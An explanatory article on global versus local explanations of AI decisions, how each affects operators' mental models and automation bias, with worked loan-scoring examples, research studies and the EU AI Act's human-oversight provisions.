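# Global and local explanations of AI decisions: their effect on automation bias and operators' mental models

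## What are global and local explanations, and what do overseers need them for?

A global explanation describes how an AI system decides in general, for example by listing the factors it considers and the weight of each. A local explanation describes why the system gave one particular output, such as the refusal of a loan. Both belong to explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make automated decisions understandable to people. The distinction matters to operators, the people who use or oversee a system and can accept, change or reject its output. They have to judge individual outputs, and they should do that better if they also know what kinds of cases the system tends to get wrong. Few experiments have directly compared whether global or local explanations help operators more.

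Programs that explain themselves date back to the 1970s, when expert systems ran on hand-written rules and could print the ones they had applied. Machine learning made explanation harder. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) observed that decision makers can understand a simple model such as logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors, and defend it to the executives who must approve it, but can do neither with a deep neural network. The review lists the difference between global and local explanations among the points to consider when evaluating such systems.

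### The main forms

The simplest global explanation is a set of feature weights, with one number per input feature that gives the direction and strength of its effect across all cases. A rule list instead describes the system as a series of if-then statements applied in order (for example, refuse if the debt ratio exceeds 60%; otherwise approve if the applicant has never missed a payment). Few modern systems are simple enough for either, so developers often train a surrogate model, typically a short decision tree, to reproduce the system's outputs, and show operators the surrogate.

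Surrogates raise the problem of fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what the system does. A decision tree that agrees with the system on 90 cases in 100 misdescribes the other ten, and those may well be the unusual cases in which the system is also most likely to err. Even when the tree and the system produce the same output, they may have reached it in different ways.

Weights and rules are of limited use for explaining agents, which are systems that act over many steps, such as a program that plays a game or drives a car. Researchers instead use strategy summaries, which are global explanations that show the agent's behaviour in a few selected situations. The viewer has to infer how the agent behaves in other situations.

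The most common type of local explanation is feature attribution, which scores how much each input feature contributed to one output. For images, the equivalent is highlighting the part of a scan or photograph that most influenced the result. Counterfactual explanations instead describe a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the bank would have approved this loan if the debt ratio had been ten points lower. Fidelity is also a concern for local explanations, since many attribution methods only approximate the system's behaviour around the case in question.

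### A loan score as an example

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this formula:

score = 2 × income + 3 × credit history − 4 × debt ratio

Each feature is measured as its distance from the average applicant, in units that make the three comparable, so someone who is average on everything scores zero. The bank approves anyone who scores above zero. The global explanation is the three weights, and debt has the heaviest. A feature attribution multiplies each weight by the applicant's own value for that feature. Applicant A has a somewhat above-average income, a very good credit history and exactly average debt. Applicant B has the same income and credit history but far more debt.

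| Feature | Weight | A's value | A's contribution | B's value | B's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +2 | 1 | +2 | 1 | +2 |
| Credit history | +3 | 2 | +6 | 2 | +6 |
| Debt ratio | −4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −12 |
| **Score** | | | **8** | | **−4** |

A's local explanation attributes six points to credit history, two to income and none to debt. These numbers are all correct, but an operator who had seen only this explanation could reasonably conclude that the score depends mainly on credit history and that debt hardly matters. That operator would then expect the bank's system to approve B too, but it refuses B by a wide margin. An operator who knew the weights would have predicted the refusal with a little arithmetic.

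How much a local explanation hides depends on the case and on the form of the explanation. B's attribution gives debt a contribution of −12, so anyone who also sees B's debt ratio can work out the weight on debt. A counterfactual for A would also have revealed it. A loses the approval if debt rises by 2 units, whereas income would have to fall by 4 or credit history by about 2.7, so the smallest single change that flips the decision is in debt.

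The example also makes the global explanation look better than it would for a more complex model. Because the formula only adds up weighted inputs, its three weights describe the model completely. In a neural network, the effect of debt may depend on income, loan size and dozens of other inputs, so a list of average weights may not describe any actual applicant correctly.

### Borderline cases

Some explanations are neither clearly global nor clearly local. An image classifier might show a prototype, a typical picture of the class it has chosen, next to a new photograph. The prototype represents the class in general, but the operator sees it because of this one photograph, and it doesn't show how the system weighs the features of an image. A rule such as "above-average income and no missed payments, therefore approve" reads like general policy even when it holds only for applicants similar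 to the current one. Researchers have sometimes called both global, including in experiments on whether people accept wrong advice, so it is safer to go by what participants saw on their screens than by the label.

A behaviour description, by contrast, states how well a system performs on a named group of cases, for instance that a scan reader misses a third of small bleeds in patients over eighty. It is general, but it describes the system's results, not its reasoning. It shows the operator a failure mode, a recurring kind of case in which the system errs, and so helps to locate the error boundary, the line between the cases the system handles well and those it gets wrong. A loan officer could know all three weights in the bank's formula and still not know that the score does badly for self-employed people whose income varies from year to year. That fact alone would be enough for the officer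 to identify which files to reopen.

### Mental models and how researchers test them

An explanation of any kind can help only by changing what the operator believes or does. The operator's beliefs about the system make up a mental model, which the operator uses to predict what the system will do. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, describe mental models as simplified representations that let people take in new information and make predictions with little effort. They expect a more accurate model to lead to better use of the AI, and an incomplete or wrong one to lead to misplaced reliance. Their examples of people with good mental models are doctors who know which diseases and patient groups the AI predicts well, and drivers who know when to take over from the assistance system. Both examples involve knowing where the system succeeds, which doesn't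 require much knowledge of how it works inside.

Researchers can't observe beliefs directly, so they need a task that reveals them. The usual one is forward prediction, in which people say what the system will do on a new case before they see its output. In the loan example, the experimenter would show participants B's file and ask whether the system will approve the loan. Mueller and colleagues thought prediction tasks were promising for studying mental models when combined with interviews afterwards. The interviews matter because a participant can predict well for poor reasons, such as assuming that banks favor good credit histories, which is often true but requires no insight into this system.

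Forward prediction is also only part of an overseer's task. To foresee an error, an operator must both predict the output and have grounds to think it wrong. Someone with a perfect mental model of the loan formula but no knowledge of lending would predict every decision without being able to tell which ones were mistakes.

How much people rely on an AI gives indirect evidence about their mental models of it, but this evidence is easy to misread. Steyvers and Kumar discuss a well-known experiment in which people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes preferred to rely on human judgement, even though the algorithm did better on average. The participants had only one chance to delegate and never learned what their choice led to, yet many took the result as proof of a general aversion to algorithms. In later experiments with repeated decisions, people adjusted their reliance to their own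 confidence, the AI's expressed confidence and its overall performance, and they came close to the best possible strategy. Some did so without any feedback on accuracy, by judging the AI on the questions they were sure about.

Ordinary use already teaches people something about a system's reliability, and an explanation has to add to that. The form this learning takes is less clear. Steyvers and Kumar allow that people may rely on simple learned habits without any explicit picture of the AI's abilities. If so, an operator could rely on a system sensibly and still fail a forward prediction test, so evidence from reliance and evidence from prediction tests may not agree. Little is also known about how beliefs about a system change over months or years, which is how long most operators would use one.

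### Automation bias and measures of reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice too much weight and to check it too little. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the system did not flag it. For example, an AI tool might search head scans for acute bleeding, highlight suspect areas and give a probability. A radiologist who reports a bleed because the tool marked a harmless shadow makes an error of commission, and one who misses a real bleed because the tool left the area unmarked makes an error of omission. Highlighting may help with the false alarm by showing the radiologist where to look twice, but it does little for the missed bleed, because there is no mark to inspect. Experiments that give participants explicit advice on every case measure errors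 of commission and mostly leave out errors of omission.

The standard measures are overreliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance, which means rejecting it when it is right. Researchers usually report overreliance as the share of wrong outputs that people accept. They have to report the two measures separately, because a combined figure can improve while one of them gets worse.

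Suppose a system advises on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right on 80. Without explanations, operators accept 72 of the 80 right outputs and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so underreliance is 10% and overreliance is 50%. They make 82 correct decisions, because rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question gives the right one. An explanation is then added that makes every output more convincing, whether right or wrong. Operators now accept all 80 right outputs and 12 wrong ones, and correct decisions rise to 88. The explanation would look successful in a study that measured only accuracy, even though overreliance rose to 60%.

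AI advice is often better than unaided human judgement. Steyvers and Kumar note that in such settings people improve just by always following the advice, which leaves open why anyone should employ them to oversee the AI. They propose a stricter standard, complementarity, which requires the human and AI together to outperform either one alone.

Even a correct overreliance figure isn't enough to show automation bias, because people sometimes accept a wrong output when they would have made the same mistake without help. Researchers therefore add a comparison group that works without the AI, or ask people for an answer before showing the advice and count how often they switch to the AI's wrong answer.

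### What effective oversight takes

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when needed. It judges oversight effective if harm becomes less likely and less severe. The least demanding form is taking over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. It is harder to detect errors and decide whether to override them. Harder still is what the paper calls synergy, where people correct the wrong outputs, leave the right ones alone, and do better with the AI than either would alone.

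Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which overseers look for cues to trouble among a great deal of normal behaviour. The two reliance measures suit this view because together they can distinguish better detection from general suspicion. An explanation that helps operators tell good output from bad lowers overreliance, underreliance or both, and raises neither. If it only makes them more suspicious of everything, overreliance falls but underreliance rises. Gaube and colleagues add that cues must be available and that overseers must notice them and interpret them correctly. Explanations are one source of cues, alongside system logs, uncertainty estimates and alerts. They also warn that explainability does not guarantee understanding or reliable intervention.

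The framework also separates oversight by time scale, and the need for explanations plausibly changes with it. In real-time oversight, for example, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report. Systemic oversight involves examining many outputs together, as when a designer watches for a gradual decline in performance and retrains the model. An explanation of the one report is clearly useful to the radiologist, but the designer needs to know what the system does across patients, which is slow to learn from explanations of individual cases.

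Front-line overseers may also want a general picture of the AI. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science checked an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about more selective approaches, such as using what they had understood of the AI's strengths and weaknesses to look for points it had awarded unjustly. Insight into the AI's capabilities and decision process was among the four needs identified in the workshops. Faas and colleagues did not test whether such insight would have helped participants find more of the grading errors.

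Sterz and colleagues, as summarised by Faas and colleagues, argue that overseers are effective only if they have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise and reduce risks, control over their own conduct (they are not exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly. Explanations mainly supply knowledge, so they are of little use to an operator who has no authority to overrule the loan score.

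### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union has written some of these demands into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include credit scoring for loans, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. Oversight is meant to address the risks that remain after other safeguards. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists risk management, data governance, transparency, accuracy and cybersecurity among these safeguards.

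The requirements on the European Commission's *Article 14* page divide much as global and local explanations do, though the page mentions neither. Providers, the companies that put a system on the market, must supply it in a way that enables overseers to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" and to monitor its operation for anomalies and unexpected performance. This requires knowledge of the system across cases, which a global explanation or a behaviour description could supply. Overseers must also be able to interpret the system's output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available, and local explanations fit this requirement most naturally. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to stop the system. The law doesn't specify which form of explanation, if any, a provider should use for each purpose.

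Article 14 also names automation bias, which is unusual for a statute. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Awareness is a modest goal, because a person can know about the bias and still show it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, also criticise the provision for putting the duty on providers. A system's design and the context of its use can both cause the bias, and deployers, the organisations that use the system, control much of that context. They also think a duty of awareness is hard to enforce.

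These requirements do not apply yet. Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation. Systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The same law also weakened a related duty. Providers and deployers must now support the development of their staff's AI literacy but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient, according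 to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

A separate provision, set out on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, lets someone whom a decision significantly and adversely affects obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions based on Annex III systems, except those for critical infrastructure. This is mostly a right to a local explanation, and its purpose differs from the overseer's. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision. A counterfactual would serve applicant B well: the bank would have approved the loan if B's debt had been less than two units above average. The loan officer needs more than this to decide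 whether the score is safe to use on the next hundred applicants.

Article 86 is not in the postponed part of the Act, so it appears to apply from the general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the right it grants depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the Omnibus postponed the classification rules to December 2027. Until then, it is uncertain which decisions, if any, the right covers.

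## Why might knowing a system's overall logic help people foresee its errors?

Operators can study a global explanation before the system handles its first real case. They can compare its rules with what they know about the subject, and if a rule looks wrong, they know which cases to watch, including kinds that have not come up yet. A local explanation covers only one output, so operators who have only local explanations must wait for a troublesome case and then recognise it.

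### A dangerous rule found before use

In a classic example from the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, but another method, which produced readable rules, had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than the rest. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below the average. A model that used the pattern to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger.

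The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern, and the researchers knew several ways to remove it. They still chose logistic regression, because they could not find out what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received unusually aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned to predict low risk for them. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could correct that by changing one weight. However, it was worse at ranking patients by risk: on one dataset, it ranked a patient who died as riskier than one who survived 77% of the time, compared with 86% for the neural network.

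Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature and for a few pairs of features. Experts can read each curve and redraw it if it looks wrong. The model was slightly more accurate than the alternatives they tested, including logistic regression and random forests. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also gave lower risk scores to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

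A local explanation could also have revealed the asthma rule, but only to a doctor who looked at an asthmatic patient's attribution and noticed that asthma had lowered the score. By then the model would already have recommended sending that patient home. The example is weaker evidence about ordinary operators, because the rule was found by researchers who had time to examine a model before release. They did not test whether doctors who had read the curves would reject more wrong advice.

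### Checking the decision at hand

Local explanations describe the case the operator has to decide, so the operator can check them against the facts. If the bank's system gives an applicant six points for credit history but the file shows a string of missed payments, something is wrong with the input. The operator could not detect this from the general weights alone.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a way out and highlights the path. Finding a path takes a long search, but tracing one is quick, so people can catch a false path whether or not the AI is better at mazes than they are. Similarly, a sentence from a trusted source lets people check an AI's answer about where Einstein was born. Fok and Weld reviewed the published experiments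 and found five in which an explanation clearly helped people and AI together outperform either alone. In all five, the explanation allowed this sort of check. However, they classified the experiments after the results were known, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

Most local explanations don't let operators check whether a decision is correct. A feature attribution for a loan shows what moved the score, but the applicant may still default. Fok and Weld point out that an AI can be wrong for a plausible reason, in which case the explanation gives the operator no cause for doubt. It can also be right for a bad reason, which may lead an operator who notices to reject a correct answer. They don't think general weights help with a single decision either. But they accept that explanations faithful to the system's reasoning may help people understand its abilities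 better over time, which is the benefit advocates of global explanations seek.

Local explanations should also be easier to make faithful. A local surrogate has to match the system only for inputs close to the case in question, as *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) notes, whereas a global one has to match it everywhere. In practice, local fidelity varies. LIME, a widely used method, slightly alters the case many times, records the system's outputs and fits a simple weighted sum to them. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) found LIME's approximations less accurate and less stable than those of a modified version it proposes. In one experiment in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), a local surrogate matched the system much less well near the case it was explaining than across the whole neighbourhood of altered copies. A good average score can therefore hide a poor explanation of the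 decision the operator is looking at.

### Learning an error boundary from experience

People can also learn where a system fails by using it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied what makes this easy or hard. They distinguish a system's decision boundary, between the cases it approves and those it refuses, from its error boundary, between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. An operator deciding whether to accept the system's advice needs to know the error boundary.

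Their participants, 25 online workers in each condition, played a game in which objects moved along an assembly line and an AI called Marvin judged whether each was defective. A worker could accept Marvin's judgement, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a "compute" button that gave the correct answer and paid nothing. With these payoffs, accepting makes sense only when Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers decided at random which objects counted as defective. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), which describes the game, explains that this kept anyone from being or becoming an expert at the task itself. Workers could therefore do well only by working out when Marvin failed.

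Workers did learn this, often indirectly. In one worker's game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After an early loss, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles. The worker then lost money on small blue ones, learned to override those too, and later made a mistake on another red one. The worker settled on the right rule, that colour was irrelevant, only around the middle of the game.

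Workers earned more when Marvin had a simple error boundary, failing on one kind of object, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They also tended to earn less as the number of visible features grew. This may be because they had more possible rules to narrow down from memory, one object at a time. If objects have three features with two possible values each, there are 12 rules of the form "red and square", but 66 ways to pair two such rules. With five features, there are 40 single rules.

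Randomness made learning harder still. In some conditions Marvin was always right outside the problem group and wrong on 70%, 85% or all of the objects within it. The share of workers who chose correctly rose over time in these conditions, though more slowly when the errors were less regular. In another condition Marvin was wrong on 85% of the problem group and 15% of everything else, and the share who chose correctly stayed close to half. When errors can occur anywhere, a worker who loses money may have the wrong rule or may just have been unlucky. The payoffs probably contributed too, because accepting Marvin's advice outside the problem group now earned only 1 cent on average, with a 16-cent loss about once in seven objects, so a cautious worker had little reason to trust it.

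These results probably overstate how well people learn. Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove careless ones, and the workers got immediate feedback on every choice. A loan officer may wait years to see a default and never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), little research since then has compared different patterns of AI error.

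The experiment also included no explanations, so although it shows that people benefit from knowing the error boundary, it doesn't test whether a global explanation would teach it to them. Bansal and colleagues caution that an explanation may describe how a system works without making clear when it will fail. They suggest explaining the error boundary directly, which is similar to the behaviour descriptions tested in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023).

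### When overriding improves accuracy

A simple calculation shows how much an operator gains from knowing the error boundary. Suppose an AI is right in 85% of cases, and an operator deciding alone is right 75% of the time, both when the AI is right and when it is wrong. An operator who rejects the AI's advice decides the case alone, and so can reject a wrong answer and still get the case wrong. Let h be the share of wrong advice that the operator rejects, and f the share of right advice that the operator rejects. In the terms used earlier, h is 100% minus overreliance, and f is underreliance.

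Right advice makes up 0.85 of all cases, and the operator spoils a quarter of the right answers rejected, which costs 0.85 × 0.25 × f. Wrong advice makes up 0.15, and the operator repairs three quarters of the wrong answers rejected, which gains 0.15 × 0.75 × h. Together:

joint accuracy = 0.85 − 0.2125f + 0.1125h

Overriding therefore improves accuracy only if h, the share of wrong advice an operator rejects, is more than about 1.9 times f, the share of right advice they reject. An operator who rejects half of the wrong advice and a fifth of the right advice reaches about 86% accuracy. If the same operator rejects 30% of the right advice, accuracy drops to about 84%, which is worse than accepting all the advice. An explanation that makes people more suspicious of all advice raises h and f by the same amount, and so lowers accuracy.

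Overriding the AI also improves accuracy within any group of cases where the AI is less accurate than the operator, which here means below 75%. Suppose the AI's errors are concentrated, so that it is right 40% of the time in one tenth of cases and 90% of the time in the rest. Its overall accuracy is still 85%, but whether overriding helps now depends on which cases the operator overrides.

| Cases the operator decides alone | Joint accuracy |
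|---|---|
| None | 85.0% |
| The tenth where the AI is weak | 88.5% |
| A tenth chosen at random | 84.0% |
| A tenth where the AI is strong | 83.5% |
| All | 75.0% |

The operator does not need to identify the weak tenth of cases perfectly. If the operator still overrides a tenth of all cases, accuracy improves when more than 30% of the overridden cases belong to the weak group, and is unchanged at exactly 30%. A rough idea of a failure mode can therefore be useful, but a confident and mistaken one does more harm than overriding at random.

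It is optimistic to assume that the operator does equally well whether or not the AI erred. Steyvers and Kumar point out that real AI systems' judgements are correlated with people's to some degree, a correlation that experiments with simulated advice leave out. A blurred scan, for example, may mislead both the radiologist and the software. If the operator is right in 75% of cases overall but in only half of those that the AI gets wrong, h has to be more than 2.3 times f. The correlation can also be negative when the operator has information that the AI lacks. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who knows whether a patient takes the prescribed medicine, which the electronic record may not show.

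### Knowing the logic and knowing the errors

An operator who knows how the system decides cannot necessarily find the weak tenth, although the case for global explanations assumes so. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes two lines drawn through the same set of cases. One separates the cases by their true answers and the other by the system's answers, and the errors lie between the two. In the loan example, the system's line runs through all the applicants who score exactly zero, and the true line divides those who would repay from those who would not. The three weights determine the system's line exactly but contain no information about the true line.

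Chen and colleagues prove two theorems about explanations derived from the model alone, which include feature attributions, counterfactuals and most other common methods. Such an explanation can help people predict the system's output on a case if they have not seen that output. Once they have seen it, the explanation cannot further improve their understanding of the right answer, or of whether the system is wrong, unless they know something about the task. This is because the output and the explanation come from the same model, and the proof assumes that the model has already used everything it contains to produce its best answer. In the paper's example, an alien who knows no human language is sorting articles by topic. The alien can learn from highlighted words that the model links "basketball" with sport, but cannot tell whether the link is correct.

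The theorems concern single cases, but the reasoning seems to extend to global explanations. The alien would learn much more about the model from a complete list of its weights, but nothing about sport.

A global explanation can help operators foresee errors because they usually know something about the task. Chen and colleagues describe two kinds of relevant knowledge. People may know that a feature should not count, such as race in predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, or that it should count in the opposite direction. A loan officer who knows how much self-employed people's earnings vary, and learns that a credit score uses last year's income, could foresee that the score will be less reliable for those applicants.

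This knowledge can also mislead. In one dataset of hotel reviews, a model treated the word "Chicago" as a clue to whether a review was fake. The clue was useful because the hotels were in Chicago, and people paid to invent reviews were less likely to mention specific details such as streets and neighbourhoods. Someone who found the clue absurd and overrode the model whenever "Chicago" mattered would have lost a useful signal. To judge the rule in the pneumonia example, doctors had to know both that asthma is dangerous and that the hospital had treated asthmatic patients differently. Whether the rule was an error also depended on how the model was used. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describes the pneumonia model as good for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen under existing care, but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

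In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write a cover letter with an AI assistant that had a language error in two of every five suggestions. Half first watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the rest watched a longer one that also explained how it produced suggestions. The second group understood the system better but handed in letters with more errors. They also accepted more of the flawed suggestions, according to an exploratory analysis. The study was small, and fewer people in the second group were native English speakers, although the researchers found no sign that this explained the difference. The longer video taught the system's logic, which gave no clue to the errors because the researchers had added them in a separate step.

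In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), understanding the system meant knowing when it would fail. The researchers built combat-game AIs that stopped attacking under specific conditions, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map while the player had an odd number of marines. Participants with better mental models made better choices about when to use the AI. Those who understood the condition could also keep the AI working by drawing enemies out of that quarter. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* likewise concludes that understanding the underlying technology is not enough and that people must also analyse how the AI behaves. Players who won more often estimated the AI's abilities better, though winning may have taught them to do so.

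### What simplified descriptions leave out

Even operators who know the task well can compare their knowledge only with what the explanation contains, and a global explanation short enough to read may omit the exceptions they need. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for querying explanations, includes an example in which the global surrogate for a neural network is a decision tree limited to three questions in a row. Such a tree sorts all cases into at most eight groups and gives every case in a group the same answer.

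Suppose a hospital's neural network wrongly treats asthma as protective, and 4% of patients have asthma. A decision tree built to approximate the network can omit asthma and still agree with it on 96% of patients. Including asthma would add at most four percentage points, so a procedure that maximizes overall agreement will probably use the tree's few splits on features that divide larger groups, such as age and blood pressure. A doctor who reads the tree will see no sign of this error, and the high fidelity score gives the doctor a reason to think the tree is complete.

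Something similar may have happened in the pneumonia project. The readable rules were a separate model trained on the same data, and the researchers used them to infer what the neural network had probably learned. The rules revealed the asthma problem but included nothing about chest pain or heart disease. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later conference abstract, says the network had probably learned to treat both as signs of low risk. Nobody realised this until the newer, more detailed model showed the same patterns.

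*Context-Adaptive Inference* warns that a global surrogate can hide differences in how the system treats groups of cases. It advises developers to report where local and global explanations disagree and to mark the regions where the global explanation is unreliable. These marks would show operators where not to trust the global explanation, but not where the system is wrong, since the system may correctly handle exceptions that the explanation leaves out.

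A global explanation can avoid this problem if it is the model itself, as with the curves of Caruana and colleagues, but it can then be too long to read. Their pneumonia model has 56 terms, few enough for an expert to read them all. The same researchers also built a model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They gave local explanations of this model instead of presenting it in full, showing the six terms that added most to the predicted risk of each of three patients.

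## Which kind of explanation gives people a more accurate picture of a system?

A longer explanation can describe more of a system, but operators benefit only from the parts they understand. Some studies measure tested understanding by asking people to predict outputs, pick out the features that matter or describe how the system works. Others measure felt understanding by asking people to rate how well they understand the system, and the two measures often disagree. The few studies that directly compare global and local explanations of classifiers and recommenders find no reliable advantage for either in tested understanding.

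### Covering more of the system

An early study, *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), varied the completeness and soundness of explanations separately. Completeness is how much of the system an explanation covers. Soundness, which is close to fidelity, is how accurately the explanation describes what it covers. In the study, 17 people without a computer science background listened to up to eight songs picked by a working music recommender. After each song, they said why they thought the system had chosen it.

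The recommender searched about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 whose tastes were most like the participant's, and picked 20 artists they listened to. It then used the votes of 100 decision trees to predict which of those artists' songs the participant would enjoy. Everyone received a sheet of reasons for each song, a sheet about the choice of artists, and a list of all the song features the system could use. The two groups with the most complete explanations also got a flow chart of the whole process and saw all 15 similar listeners, while the other groups saw five or ten. The most sound song sheets showed a sample of the real decision trees, and the least sound sheets replaced all 100 trees with one rule about one feature, such as loudness.

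The researchers scored each mental model from 0 to 10 by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones. Three of the four best scores, including the highest at 8.4, came from people given explanations that were both very complete and very sound. People given very sound but incomplete explanations had some of the worst scores. The two groups with the most complete explanations also named more features that the system used (5.5 per person, versus 4.3 in the other groups) and fewer that it did not use (4.6 versus 6.3). Participants seldom consulted the flow chart, but half of those who did described the process correctly, a higher rate than for any other sheet.

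The flow chart is a global explanation, so this result gives global explanations some support. But the more complete versions also added local details, such as the system's confidence in each song, and every group saw the global list of features. Each group had only four or five people, so the differences are at most suggestive.

People can also easily overlook a correct global explanation. The list of features was complete, yet every participant at some point assumed that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice. One participant had read the list several times and still asked whether the computer took lyrics into account.

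Participants were also poor judges of their explanations. When asked separately whether the explanations were accurate and whether they covered everything important, they answered both questions almost identically. The group with complete but unsound explanations wrongly rated them as incomplete, and it included the three people who trusted their explanations least.

### Inferring the general logic from single decisions

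Operators who see only local explanations must work out the system's overall logic themselves. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) suspected that people would overrate how well they had done this. Psychologists call this kind of overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. For example, people think they know how a bicycle works until they have to explain it.

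Participants played private lenders on a crowd-lending site, where a model of 100 decision trees predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven features. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, with each cell shaded red or blue according to its Shapley value, a feature attribution that divides the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among the features. The average predicted risk was 32%, and having three or more dependants lowered one borrower's predicted risk by seven percentage points. Participants could call up new sets of 16 requests and invent borrowers to see what the model would predict. They therefore had far more material than an operator gets from seeing one explanation at a time.

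Forty people took part with a moderator watching by video, and 107 crowd workers took part alone. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages.

| Stage | Moderated group | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | (no such stage) | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
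| After a test of their understanding | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made crowd workers feel that they understood the model better. But by the end, 72% of them and 63% of the moderated group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations. Seeing their test results lowered ratings in both groups, while taking the test did not. Writing an account of the model had already lowered ratings in the moderated group. The crowd workers had explored the explanations for less than four minutes, compared with almost ten in the moderated group. Most of the crowd workers noticed the gaps in their understanding only when they saw their mistakes.

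The test had eight questions. Six asked participants to place a borrower's predicted risk in one of five bands, and two asked them to pick the riskiest or safest of three borrowers. Guessing would give about 1.9 correct answers (6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3). The moderated group averaged 2.85 and the crowd workers 2.66, so both had learned something, but they got only about a third of the questions right. Chromik and colleagues did not test a group that saw no explanations or a group that saw a global one. Their study shows that people overrate what they learn from local explanations, but not whether a global explanation would have taught them more.

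### Where generalising goes wrong

Six of the moderated participants thought aloud. They scanned the columns for rules that always held, then found exceptions. One decided that credit history affected the prediction independently of everything else, but found a counterexample after calling up a few more sets of loans. Some summarized exceptions in memorable phrases, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, and missed that another feature, such as gender, also affected the prediction. Others expected each feature's effect to go consistently in one direction and called the model illogical when it did not. Several found it hard to tell whether an odd case was a fluke or part of a pattern.

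Interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on another, are especially hard to infer from attributions. Suppose a model predicts a 35% risk of default for self-employed borrowers in rural areas and 15% for everyone else. Half of all borrowers are self-employed. Half of the self-employed live in rural areas, as do half of the others, so the average prediction is 20%. The Shapley values are as follows:

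| Borrower | Predicted risk | Points for type of work | Points for location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, rural | 35% | +7.5 | +7.5 |
| Self-employed, urban | 15% | +2.5 | −7.5 |
| Employee, rural | 15% | −7.5 | +2.5 |
| Employee, urban | 15% | −2.5 | −2.5 |

To calculate these values, the method reveals a borrower's features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each feature moves the expected prediction. For the self-employed borrower in a city, revealing the type of work first raises the expected risk from 20% to 25%. If the location comes first, it lowers the risk to 15%, and the type of work then changes nothing. The average effect of the type of work is therefore +2.5 points.

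The model would still predict 15% if this borrower were an employee, but an operator could easily read the attribution to mean that self-employment makes the borrower slightly riskier in the model. For the rural borrower, the attribution gives self-employment 7.5 points, but being an employee would lower the prediction by 20 points. Both values are correct by their own definition, but neither shows how the prediction would change if the borrower's work changed.

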